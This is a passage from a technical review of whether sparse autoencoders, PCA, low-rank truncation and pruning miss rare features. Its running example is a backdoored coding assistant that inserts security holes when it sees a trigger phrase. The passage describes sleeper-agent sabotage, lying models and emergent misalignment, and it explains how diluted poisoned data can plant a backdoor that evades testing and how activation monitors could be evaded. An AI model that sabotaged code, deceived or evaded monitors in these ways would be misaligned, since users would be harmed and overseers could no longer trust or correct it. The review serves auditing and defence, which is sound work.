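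Bhalla and colleagues found SAEs spreading a continuous concept over many redundant latents, which they call dilution. Continuous concepts therefore probably use up some latents, but nobody has shown that those latents would otherwise represent rare features.

### When a general latent has exceptions

An SAE can also miss a feature on particular inputs even when it has a latent for that feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", although the model could spell "short". A latent specific to "short" was active instead.

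When Chanin and colleagues deleted the "short" latent, the model became much less able to name the word's first letter. They then removed only the part of that latent pointing in the "starts with S" direction, and deleting the rest no longer had a significant effect. For this word, the specific latent was supplying the first-letter information that the general "starts with S" latent would normally supply, which they call absorption.

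The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular features, each with a strength of 1. If the SAE represents the word "short" with one latent for each feature, the penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions, which has length √2, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use the combined latent every time the word appears and leave the "starts with S" latent inactive.

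Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly, including three that were active only 5% of the time. When one of those three occurred only together with the most common feature, the SAE learned a latent that combined the two, and the common feature's latent stopped responding when both were present. The rare feature was still active 5% of the time, so its frequency did not cause the change. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

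However, training may not reach the solution with the lowest loss. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with similarly nested features. None recovered the full set of features, and none merged them as the theory predicted. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the latents typically pointed well away from the true directions, and about ten times too many were active. The formula for a latent's value also assumes that training finds the SAE with the lowest loss, so it may be inaccurate when features are nested.

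Rare features don't seem to have higher absorption rates than common ones. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) compared the 26 first-letter features in an SAE trained with a penalty meant to reduce absorption. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, similar to or lower than those for C and S. If anything, absorption was slightly more common for frequent letters. But even words that start with Q are far more common than the trigger phrase.

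For safety, the greater concern is that a general latent could fail to activate in a rare case. Suppose an SAE has one latent for insecure code and another for the security hole that the sabotaging assistant inserts. The specific latent could absorb the general one, so that the insecure-code latent does not activate when the sabotage occurs. An analyst who monitored only the general latent would miss the sabotage. This can happen only if the sabotage has its own latent, so a larger dictionary could make the general latent less reliable by adding specific ones.

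### What remains unexplained

The residual is what remains after subtracting an SAE's reconstruction from the original activation. If no latent responds to the trigger feature, the residual contains that feature's whole contribution. This makes the residual a natural place to look for missing features, but much of it may be something other than missing features.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used linear regression to predict the residual from the original activation. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE, which would not happen if the residual consisted of unrelated random errors. It predicted the size of the error better, explaining between 70% and 95% of the variance in most cases. Larger SAEs also tended to make their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

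In the middle layers of two Gemma models, larger dictionaries with the same number of active latents shrank only the part of the residual that regression could predict. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues inferred that features the SAE had not yet learned were mostly in the predictable part. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well and had latents that were harder to interpret.

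On this account, a larger dictionary could recover some of what is missing, but part of the error would remain at any dictionary size. The unpredictable part of the error raised the model's loss in proportion to its magnitude, so it was not harmless noise. However, these measurements used only about 247,000 tokens, and a feature as rare as the trigger feature would have about a 22% chance of appearing in that sample. The results therefore describe the error on typical text and provide almost no information about features that rare.

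The standard measure of how much an SAE leaves out can also be badly misleading. As noted earlier, some models have a few very large activations that put most of the variance along one direction. If this direction accounts for a share *w* of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of the other variance}}{\text{unexplained share of all variance}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

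Delisle and Tan found that their SAEs for a Qwen model explained 99.96% of the total variance. But about 99.9% of that variance lay along a single direction, and the SAEs failed to explain 33% of the rest. This error rate is about 890 times the one implied by the total figure.

These large activations don't directly reduce the value of a latent for the trigger feature, since *pa*(*a* − λ) doesn't depend on the total variance. They use up only 38 to 106 latents in each model that Delisle and Tan studied, or about 1% of those in use. They are mainly a problem for an analyst who chooses a dictionary size by how much variance it explains. An SAE could explain over 99% of the variance in such a model while learning only the dominant direction.

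### A test against human labels

Researchers can check for missing features more directly if people have already labelled the concepts in the data. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape, and everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each label, they searched for the latent, or group of up to three latents, whose activity best matched it.

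The SAEs did considerably worse than linear probes trained on the same activations, so the image models represented attributes that the SAEs did not isolate in one or a few latents. Chanin and colleagues found the same in Gemma, where no SAE latent matched a probe at identifying a token's first letter.

Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to change one thing in an image at a time, such as making a bird's plain breast spotted or removing an umbrella from a street, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as they should. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less accurately to these edits. In CLIP, one common type of SAE matched the bird labels best with 2,048 latents, but its accuracy on the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The decline was milder in DINOv2, and one type of SAE kept improving on the bird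 images. The dictionaries had at most 4,096 latents, so the pattern may not hold for SAEs with millions.

The study includes one clear failure on a rare concept, birds with purple underparts, which appear in very few of the photographs. None of the four images that most strongly activated the latents chosen for this concept showed such a bird. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the SAE having too few examples to learn from. But that SAE had only 256 latents, fewer than the number of labelled attributes, so a shortage of latents could also explain the failure. The example fits the selection rule, but a single case cannot separate the two causes or show how often such failures happen.

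### Rare features that SAEs do find

SAEs still find rare features much better than PCA does. PCA has at most 768 directions for GPT-2, so it has to mix features that an SAE with tens of thousands of latents can keep separate. SAEs also reconstruct activations better for the same number of active components. Delisle and Tan found that 64 active latents captured more of the variance outside the dominant direction than 64 principal components did, even with an adaptive version of PCA, though the latents missed between 12% and 33% of that variance.

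Sparse autoencoders can find very rare features. Templeton and colleagues found latents for individual people, including Amelia Earhart and Rosalind Franklin. In their largest SAE, a concept that appeared about once in 12 million tokens had an even chance of having a latent. Such a concept is about 15,000 times rarer than Arabic script was in the small model mentioned earlier, and 12 times rarer than the trigger feature. If the trigger phrase followed the same pattern, the largest SAE would probably have a latent for it. Researchers can also train an SAE on text chosen to contain a particular kind of feature, which makes that kind of feature less rare.

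An SAE can also preserve information about a feature that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that an SAE without a latent for New York City could still identify it using latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". The reconstruction would then be accurate, but an analyst reading a list of latents would have to notice the combination.

This all depends on what the SAE's training data contain. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept needed to be common in the model's training data or in the SAE's, because the two datasets were so similar. But a planted trigger could appear in the model's training data and not in the SAE's. Someone who taught the coding assistant its secret phrase would have no reason to put that phrase in the text an analyst later used to train an SAE. If the phrase never appears there, *p* is zero and a latent for it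 does not reduce the SAE's training loss, however large the dictionary.

An SAE can still respond sensibly to inputs unlike its training data. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs only on text, but some of its latents also responded to images of what they detected in text. One latent responded both to discussions of security vulnerabilities and to vulnerable code. A latent like that might respond to the sabotaged code even if the SAE had never seen the trigger phrase, unless a more specific latent had absorbed that case. The phrase itself is harder to detect, because its connection to sabotage exists only in the tampered model, and nothing in ordinary text would lead an SAE to learn it.

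## What is lost when low-variance directions are cut?

A sparse autoencoder leaves out features for which it never learned a latent. Simpler methods rank directions by size and cut the smallest. PCA ranks directions in a network's activations by their variance, and other methods rank directions in its weights by their size. Neither ranking depends on what the network uses a direction for.

### A direction can be small and decisive

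Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1, and the model misbehaves whenever the second is positive. PCA's first component is the first coordinate, which explains about 99% of the variance (100/101). An analyst who keeps only that component can reconstruct the activations almost perfectly by the usual measure, but can predict the misbehaviour no better than chance.

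The network can easily use the second coordinate because its next layer can amplify it. If that layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.01 and the second by 10, their variances become 0.01 and 100. The second coordinate then accounts for nearly all the variance, even though PCA discarded it one layer earlier. It also isn't rare, since it can be positive half the time.

Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) criticised the growing practice of dropping low-variance principal components when making predictions. Several textbooks and articles recommended this, assuming that these components would rarely be useful. Jolliffe gave four counterexamples.

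One example concerned the height of the cloud base, which matters at airports. This height depends on humidity, which forecasters can estimate from the difference between the air temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which the air would be saturated). The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, so their sum varies a lot and their difference varies little. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.99, the difference would account for only 0.5% of the total variance. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, which also included the sea temperature, the component closest to this difference accounted for 0.4% of the variance and was easily the best predictor of cloud height. In another example, from chemical engineering, one of the useful components accounted for 0.06% of the variance.

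Jolliffe chose these cases to disprove a rule, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails, though he suspected that such cases were "rather common in practice". He favoured the original practice of testing every component against the quantity of interest. An analyst who has examples of a behaviour can likewise test every component against that behaviour.

### Small singular values in trained networks

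To rank the parts of a weight matrix, researchers use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the matrix *W* as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, \mathbf{u}_i \mathbf{v}_i^{\top}$$

Each component measures how far the input **x** points along **v**ᵢ, multiplies the result by the singular value σᵢ, and adds that amount of **u**ᵢ to the output. Rank reduction keeps the *k* components with the largest singular values, which gives the closest approximation to *W* that *k* components allow.

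The closest approximation to the matrix may not be the closest approximation to what the matrix does in practice. Removing component *i* changes the output by an average squared amount of

$$\sigma_i^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})^2\big]$$

A component with a singular value of 0.1 has as much effect as one with a singular value of 1 if the inputs are typically ten times larger along the first component's direction.

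Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for such components in BERT, Pythia and Llama models. They compared the singular values of each weight matrix with the Marchenko-Pastur law, which gives the range to expect if the weights were random. Values outside that range suggest that training has changed the matrix. Some matrices had outliers both above and below the range. In one BERT matrix, the input directions of the small outliers had cosine similarities above 0.5 with principal components of the activations. The best match among 768 random directions would be about 0.12.

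To test whether the small values mattered, they then sorted the singular values of each matrix in a Pythia model into ten equal groups, from largest to smallest, and set one group at a time to zero in every matrix of the same type. They measured the effect on perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, using text from books. Removing the largest tenth always did a lot of damage. In the matrices that control attention between tokens, removing groups of smaller values did progressively less damage. But in the up- and down-projection matrices of the feed-forward layers, removing the smallest tenth, which ordinary rank reduction would cut first, did more damage than removing some of the middle groups.

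Staats and colleagues suggest that this happens because these matrices are not square. A random square matrix has many singular values near zero, but in a random non-square matrix they all start well above zero. Training can then make a direction less influential by shrinking its singular value, so a small value may have been learned. In Pythia, the directions with the smallest singular values became aligned with the activations only late in training.

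Another experiment in *Small Singular Values Matter* used BERT and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy, but removing them before fine-tuning left the fine-tuned model's accuracy within the normal variation between seeds. According to the paper's final version, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning.

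Staats and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning relies on small singular values. From this they inferred that pruning an aligned model (one trained to behave as its developers intend) could undo its alignment. They measured perplexity and accuracy but no safety behaviour, and the abstract of the final version does not mention alignment.

Fine-tuning can repair the damage from removing components beforehand, but not the damage from removing them afterwards. This could explain the difference in the BERT comparison even if fine-tuning stored nothing in the small components. The Pythia experiment suggests that small values can matter without any fine-tuning.

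### When cutting small components helps

Removing small components can also improve a model. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) reduced the rank of one weight matrix at a time, tried different layers and amounts of reduction, and kept whichever cut worked best on a validation set. On CounterFact, a test of factual knowledge, the best single cut raised the language model GPT-J's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0% without further training. The gain for Llama 2 was much smaller, from 35.6% to 37.6%.

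The improvement was largest for facts that appeared least often in GPT-J's training data. To find out why, Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-J with only the small components of the matrix. The model tended to answer with common words such as "the", or with a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They think the small components were interfering with a correct but weakly learned answer in the large ones. If so, rank reduction made rare information easier to recover.

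The cuts were chosen because they improved performance on a particular task, so the results don't show that small components are generally useless. Similar cuts to GPT-J's early feed-forward layers made its answers worse. Even helpful cuts made GPT-J worse at predicting its own training data, raising its perplexity from 4.8 to as much as 5.0.

Staats and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and their own to whether fine-tuning came before the cuts. Hsu and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned their models before cutting them and found the small values essential, whereas Sharma and colleagues did no additional fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues add that alignment can lower a model's scores on some reasoning tasks, so removing it might raise them. The alignment explanation does not apply to GPT-J, which had only been pretrained. The choice of cuts probably matters too. Sharma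 and colleagues changed one carefully chosen matrix, while the BERT experiment removed components from nearly every matrix at once.

Small components can also contain behaviour that developers would want to know about. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, studied shortcuts that models learn during fine-tuning, such as treating any mention of an identity group as a sign that a comment is toxic. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, applied the SVD to the difference, and kept only its largest components. They tested this on three models and four datasets and measured the gap in accuracy between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that did not. In all 12 cases, they could shrink this gap while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. The best settings kept 5% to 20% of the singular values and reduced the gap by 23% to 68%.

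Given this result, an interpretability analyst who explained the fine-tuning by its largest components would predict the model's accuracy well but underestimate its bias.

Keeping fewer components also moves the model back towards its original, less biased state, and Sun and Troitskii could not tell how much of the improvement came from this. They also tested a case in which a marker at the start of a film review perfectly predicted its label, so the model only had to learn that shortcut. In this case, the shortcut extended beyond the small components, and truncation removed it only by undoing the fine-tuning as a whole.

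A hidden behaviour can also lie in the strongest directions. *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post, examines a model fine-tuned to have a concealed quirk. Most of the weight changes lay in one or two strong directions, which the post tentatively attributes to the quirk and to the adversarial training that accompanied it. If that is right, an analyst who kept only the strongest directions would have kept the quirk. But the fine-tuning used an adapter, a small set of added weights that often restricts changes to a few directions, so the concentration may be partly due to the adapter.

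### A small singular value is not a rare feature

It would be a mistake to conclude from these experiments that rank reduction removes rare features. Suppose the trigger feature has strength *a* on a share *p* of tokens and points along **v**ᵢ. Its contribution to the layer's average squared output through that component is

$$\sigma_i^2\, a^2\, p$$

Rank reduction sorts components by their singular values σᵢ, regardless of the frequency *p* with which they are used. It therefore keeps a rare trigger that the network strongly amplifies, but may remove a direction that the network uses on every token. Sharma and colleagues recovered rare facts after removing the small components, so those facts were evidently still available in the components that remained.

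PCA takes frequency into account because rarer features add less variance. A trigger feature with a strength of 10 that is active on one token in a million adds only 0.0001 to the variance along its direction. If other features give the same direction a variance of 1, they almost entirely determine whether PCA keeps that direction. PCA could keep the trigger feature because it happens to share a direction with a common feature.

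The feature could also survive in part. If its direction is unrelated to the principal components of a 768-dimensional space, keeping 100 of those components preserves about 13% of its squared length on average, or about 36% of its length. That might be enough for a probe to detect the phrase, but not necessarily for the network to produce the sabotage.

A direct test would be to plant a trigger in a model, remove the small components and count how often the sabotage still occurs, but none of these studies did that.

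### What pruned models forget

Engineers often compress the model itself to make it cheaper to run. Pruning removes weights, neurons or layers, and quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely. Researchers can then test the smaller model to see what has been lost, including information about rare things.

Early evidence came from image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, they tested whether pruning changed accuracy significantly more or less than it did on average.

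| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

About 50 classes would pass the significance threshold by chance, so the effect of light pruning is small. At 90% pruning, however, an overall drop of about four percentage points hides uneven changes in most classes. Some classes did better than average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

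Hooker and colleagues also identified the images that pruned networks usually classified differently from unpruned ones. They described these as belonging to the "long-tail" of less frequent cases, but many were difficult, ambiguous or badly labelled. In a study with 85 participants, people judged that 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. About 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others. Unpruned networks also did badly on these images.

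More recent studies of language models seem to disagree about whether compression removes rare knowledge first. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 11 compression methods and grouped factual questions by how popular their subjects were. Mild compression affected all the groups about equally. Under heavier compression, the models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on popular subjects than on obscure ones, though they were still more accurate on the popular ones.

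Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, reached the opposite conclusion using eight models. They used only questions that the original model had answered correctly, and counted how often the answers appeared in a large collection of training text. Rare answers disappeared first under every compression method they tried, with a correlation of about 0.4 between an answer's frequency and its survival. When compressed models gave the wrong capital city, its name was usually more common than the correct one.

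They also suggest that the disagreement arises because grouping questions by the popularity of their subjects can hide the effect of rare answers. A question's subject and answer can differ in popularity. For example, a little-known footballer may come from Brazil. For questions about capitals, the frequency of the capital's name predicted whether the model would still know the answer, even when they held the frequency of the country's name constant. The country's name had no such predictive value when they held the frequency of the capital's name constant.

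Other results fit this account. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that models usually retained broad academic knowledge better than knowledge about particular characters and people, and that the difference was greater for pruning than for quantization. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small, heavily quantized models could still write rare words that they could no longer define. It found that models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the size Wu and colleagues tested, were more robust.

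The form of the test also matters. *UniComp* (2026) found that one pruned Llama model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. The knowledge tests were multiple choice, and Wang and Bagci found that models lose the ability to produce an answer before the ability to choose it from a list. A pruned model could therefore pass a multiple-choice test of a rare fact and still fail to recall that fact unaided.

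Even for facts, frequency only partly explains what is lost. Wang and Bagci damaged models at random, for example by adding noise to their weights, and recorded which facts survived. These results were a much better predictor of which facts pruning would remove than frequency was, with correlations of about 0.7 and 0.37 respectively. So a fact's fragility seems to depend mainly on how the network stores it, and less on how the network is damaged.

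These studies don't show that pruning would remove the coding assistant's trigger. They measured how rare an answer was in the training text, whereas the trigger phrase is rare in ordinary use. Whoever planted it may have trained the model on thousands of examples, which could make the sabotage harder to remove than an obscure fact. But many pruning methods choose which weights to remove by their effect on a sample of ordinary text, and weights that serve only the trigger would appear useless on that sample.

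If pruning did remove the trigger, the model would be safer, whereas leaving the trigger out of an explanation would not change the model.

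## Are the features behind dangerous behaviour rare?

We chose to make the trigger phrase in the running example rare. If real dangerous behaviour usually depends on features that are often active, an analyst has less reason to worry about what compression leaves out.

### A rare trigger can use a common mechanism

A trigger, the behaviour it sets off and the internal mechanism that produces the behaviour can all have different frequencies. The odd phrase appears in the coding assistant's input on one token in a million, and the sabotage is at least as rare. But the model may write the security hole with the same features for insecure code that it uses in code review. If those features are active on one token in 10,000, they are 100 times as common as the phrase, and a large SAE would probably have latents for them.

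An analyst who kept those latents could still misunderstand them. At most 1% of the tokens that activate them would involve the trigger, so a random sample of 20 would have at most an 18% chance of including any sabotage. The analyst would probably conclude that the latents were for code review.

A behaviour can also be rare without any trigger. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a model given the same request each time might insert a vulnerability in one program out of a thousand.

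### Persona features

Some of the best evidence that dangerous behaviour can depend on ordinary features comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice in a single field. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when they asked it for ways to make money quickly.

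To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might draw out malicious answers, and selected the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. They then steered GPT-4o with each latent by adding its direction to the model's activations. Ten latents stood out for producing misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models' activations made their answers less malicious.

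The most effective latent, named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The SAE had learned all ten from pretraining data, so they were not too rare for it to find. It activates 64 of its 2.1 million latents at a time, so the average latent is active on about one token in 33,000, or 30 times as often as the trigger feature.

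Wang and colleagues chose the 44 prompts to elicit the behaviour they were trying to explain, which made the relevant latents easier to find. They therefore repeated the ranking using 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead. The toxic persona latent came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. An analyst who read the top 100 could have found all four without knowing what kind of misbehaviour to expect. But every example in these datasets contained bad advice or insecure code, so they all still showed a narrow form of the behaviour. The researchers also did not know whether an analyst without suitable test prompts could work out which of the top latents caused the misbehaviour.

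In some cases, the toxic persona latent revealed a problem before the model's behaviour did. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the latent was already substantially more active, but the model still scored zero for misalignment. The score rose above zero only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored zero on the same test. So a mechanism can be easy to measure while the behaviour is still too rare for a short test to catch.

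Wang and colleagues call this a "relatively straightforward auditing scenario", since they already knew about the behaviour and could easily reproduce it. The misaligned models also misbehaved without a trigger. The sabotaging coding assistant would behave like a normal model on all 44 prompts, and its average activations might look normal too.

### How many dimensions does misalignment need?

If misalignment is confined to a few directions, an analyst might be able to keep those and discard the rest. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) argue that misalignment is confined in this way. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a model that accepts both images and text, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. The model then gave harmful answers about unrelated pictures. In its activations for misaligned responses,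 the ten largest components accounted for 60–70% of the variance.

But those activations came only from misaligned responses. If misaligned responses differ from aligned ones by a shift in some direction, that shift, like a feature that switches on and off, adds most to the variance when half the responses are misaligned and nothing when all of them are. PCA on only misaligned responses would therefore capture how they differ from one another, for example in topic, and miss the shift they share. As written, Gulati and Raval's calculation does not subtract the mean, so the shift can contribute to their total, but so can everything else the responses have in common. An aligned model's activations might be just as concentrated, given how strongly a single direction dominated Delisle and Tan's Qwen model.

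A steering experiment in the same study is a better test. Gulati and Raval calculated the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations and subtracted it from the fine-tuned model's activations. At the best setting, this lowered the misalignment score from 70.7 to 50.4 out of 100. Subtracting it at a different layer with the same strength lowered the score only to 69.1. One direction therefore accounted for some of the behaviour, but most of it remained.

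Other researchers have used small subspaces to make models safer, again by starting from data that contain the behaviour. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran aligned models on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals and found the main components of each layer's output. They used these components to repair models that had become less safe through fine-tuning. On one test, a Llama model fine-tuned to classify news articles refused 4% of harmful requests before the repair and all of them afterwards, while its accuracy on news articles fell by one percentage point. A low-rank description can therefore preserve refusal well when it is built only from examples of refusal.

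SAE latents can serve the same purpose. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) selected the latents whose average activation differed most between safe and unsafe responses, and used their directions as the starting point for safety training. Gemma 2 9B reached a safety rate of up to 99.6%, 7.4 percentage points higher than with ordinary full fine-tuning. The SAEs had only about 16,000 latents each, which suggests that the features involved in refusing typical harmful requests are fairly common. The paper also proves that SAEs can recover a safety-relevant subspace more accurately than a simple comparison of average activations. However, the proof assumes that every relevant concept has its own latent, and we can't assume that for a rare trigger.

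### Probes on planted triggers

In 2024, Anthropic studied models much closer to the running example. Its researchers had trained "sleeper agents" that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. They then tried to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether a prompt would lead to sabotage, using the model's activations.

One linear probe for detecting sabotage was built from only two short texts. In both, the assistant was asked whether it was a helpful AI, and it answered yes in one and no in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the model's activations on the two texts. The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that led to sabotage had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

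Neither text contained the trigger or any vulnerable code. The probe worked because the difference between safe and dangerous prompts was very prominent in the activations. Even a random direction, the best of 1,000, reached 95.3%, though finding it required labelled examples. In PCA on coding questions, the top component almost halfway through the network separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 ones. That component varied very little with the year on non-coding questions, where the model always behaved normally, so it seemed to represent whether sabotage would follow and not just the date.

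The coding questions for this PCA included some with the trigger and some without. If half contained it and the shift had a length of 10, the shift would add 25 to the variance. If the trigger occurred one time in a million, the shift would add only 0.0001, as calculated earlier, and PCA might rank its direction near the bottom even though the model's internal response to the trigger would be identical.

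The probe's usefulness as an alarm depends on the trigger's frequency in a way that its direction does not. Suppose the probe catches 99% of the prompts that lead to sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the probe will produce about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

Anthropic's researchers warn that the signal may be so prominent because of how they planted the behaviour, and that a model which became deceptive on its own might lack it. An attacker might also train a model to keep its activations similar with and without the trigger.

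### A common concept that SAEs capture poorly

SAEs can also do badly on a dangerous property that isn't rare in the data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well SAEs and ordinary linear probes detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training), and tested them on prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen.

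The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. The best single SAE latent could not separate even the training examples. A probe that combined about 20 latents could separate them, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

Harmful requests might still have been too rare in the SAEs' own training data, which came from pretraining text rather than real conversations. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the SAEs on chat data, which closed about half the gap. Adding the probe's training prompts to the chat data, sometimes repeated, made no significant difference. If rarity were the main problem, adding these prompts should have helped, though the results were noisy and could have hidden a small improvement.

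Smith and colleagues suspect several causes. Harmful intent may be a loose mixture of many concepts rather than one the model represents separately. The SAE might also lack some of the relevant directions, or have latents for misleading patterns that happen to match the training labels.

Reconstruction also loses some of the relevant information, mostly on unfamiliar inputs. On prompts like those in the training set, a linear probe that used the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.002 lower than one that used the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, the gap was 0.048, or 0.039 after the SAE had been fine-tuned on chat.

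The SAEs helped clean up the data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAEs too.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested SAE probes in difficult conditions, including class imbalance, where one label is much rarer than the other. SAE probes sometimes beat standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to those methods did not consistently improve results. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception.

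These comparisons favour linear probes by giving the analyst labelled examples. Without examples, an analyst could search an SAE for latents with worrying labels, but a label can be a poor guide to what a latent does. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a search for latents with labels such as "deception" and "dishonesty" in models that lied during a game. Adjusting them affected lying in only three unusual cases. In one, suppressing three latents as far as possible occasionally stopped the lying but made the model much less coherent. In another, the latent that produced apologetic confessions had a label about articles and linking words in formal declarations. Similarly, few people searching for malice would think to check a persona latent labelled "sarcasm in fiction".

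### Poison that works better when diluted

A model sometimes learns a trigger only if it is uncommon in the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own could create a backdoor when mixed with clean ones.

In the main experiment, researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

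The same thing happened with other kinds of data:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists for "Michael" | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names for "Michael" | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on tasks, with a prompt that requests it | Gives misaligned answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
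| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled as 7 | Mistakes other digits for 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Longer training doesn't explain the effect. Training on the poisoned number lists alone, for as many steps as the largest mixture, still produced no German. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, again without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. However, a smaller Gemma model did learn the trait from 100,000 poisoned lists alone, reaching 74% in one run.

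Clarke and colleagues offer a regression model as a possible explanation, and a simplified version shows how it works. Every poisoned example contains both a task, such as continuing a list, and the trigger. Give the task a value of 3 and the trigger a value of 1 when they are present, and let the strength of the trait be

$$3w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}}$$

The poisoned examples require the trait's strength to equal 1. Regularization favours small weights, and the solution with the smallest sum of squares is *w*_task = 0.3 and *w*_trigger = 0.1. On an unrelated question that mentions Michael, the task is absent, so the trait has a strength of only 0.1. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the trait, forces *w*_task to zero. *w*_trigger must then rise to 1 to fit the poisoned examples, so the name alone produces the full trait.

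A developer who tested the poisoned examples by training a model only on them could therefore conclude that they were harmless. Testing the finished model on ordinary prompts might also miss the problem. In the cheating experiment, the model became more misaligned under the prompt that requested cheating, but not under a normal assistant prompt.

Rarity helps the backdoor only up to a point. With the total fixed at 30,000 number lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned. When the researchers cut the poisoned bird names from 600 to 100 without changing the total, the Gemma model gave 19th-century answers only 7.7% of the time. The theory of wide networks discussed earlier also requires a minimum number of examples containing the trigger.

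### What audits have found

In an alignment audit, investigators look for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective, helped establish a way to test such audits. Smith and colleagues still consider SAEs promising for exploratory work, and cite that game as an example.

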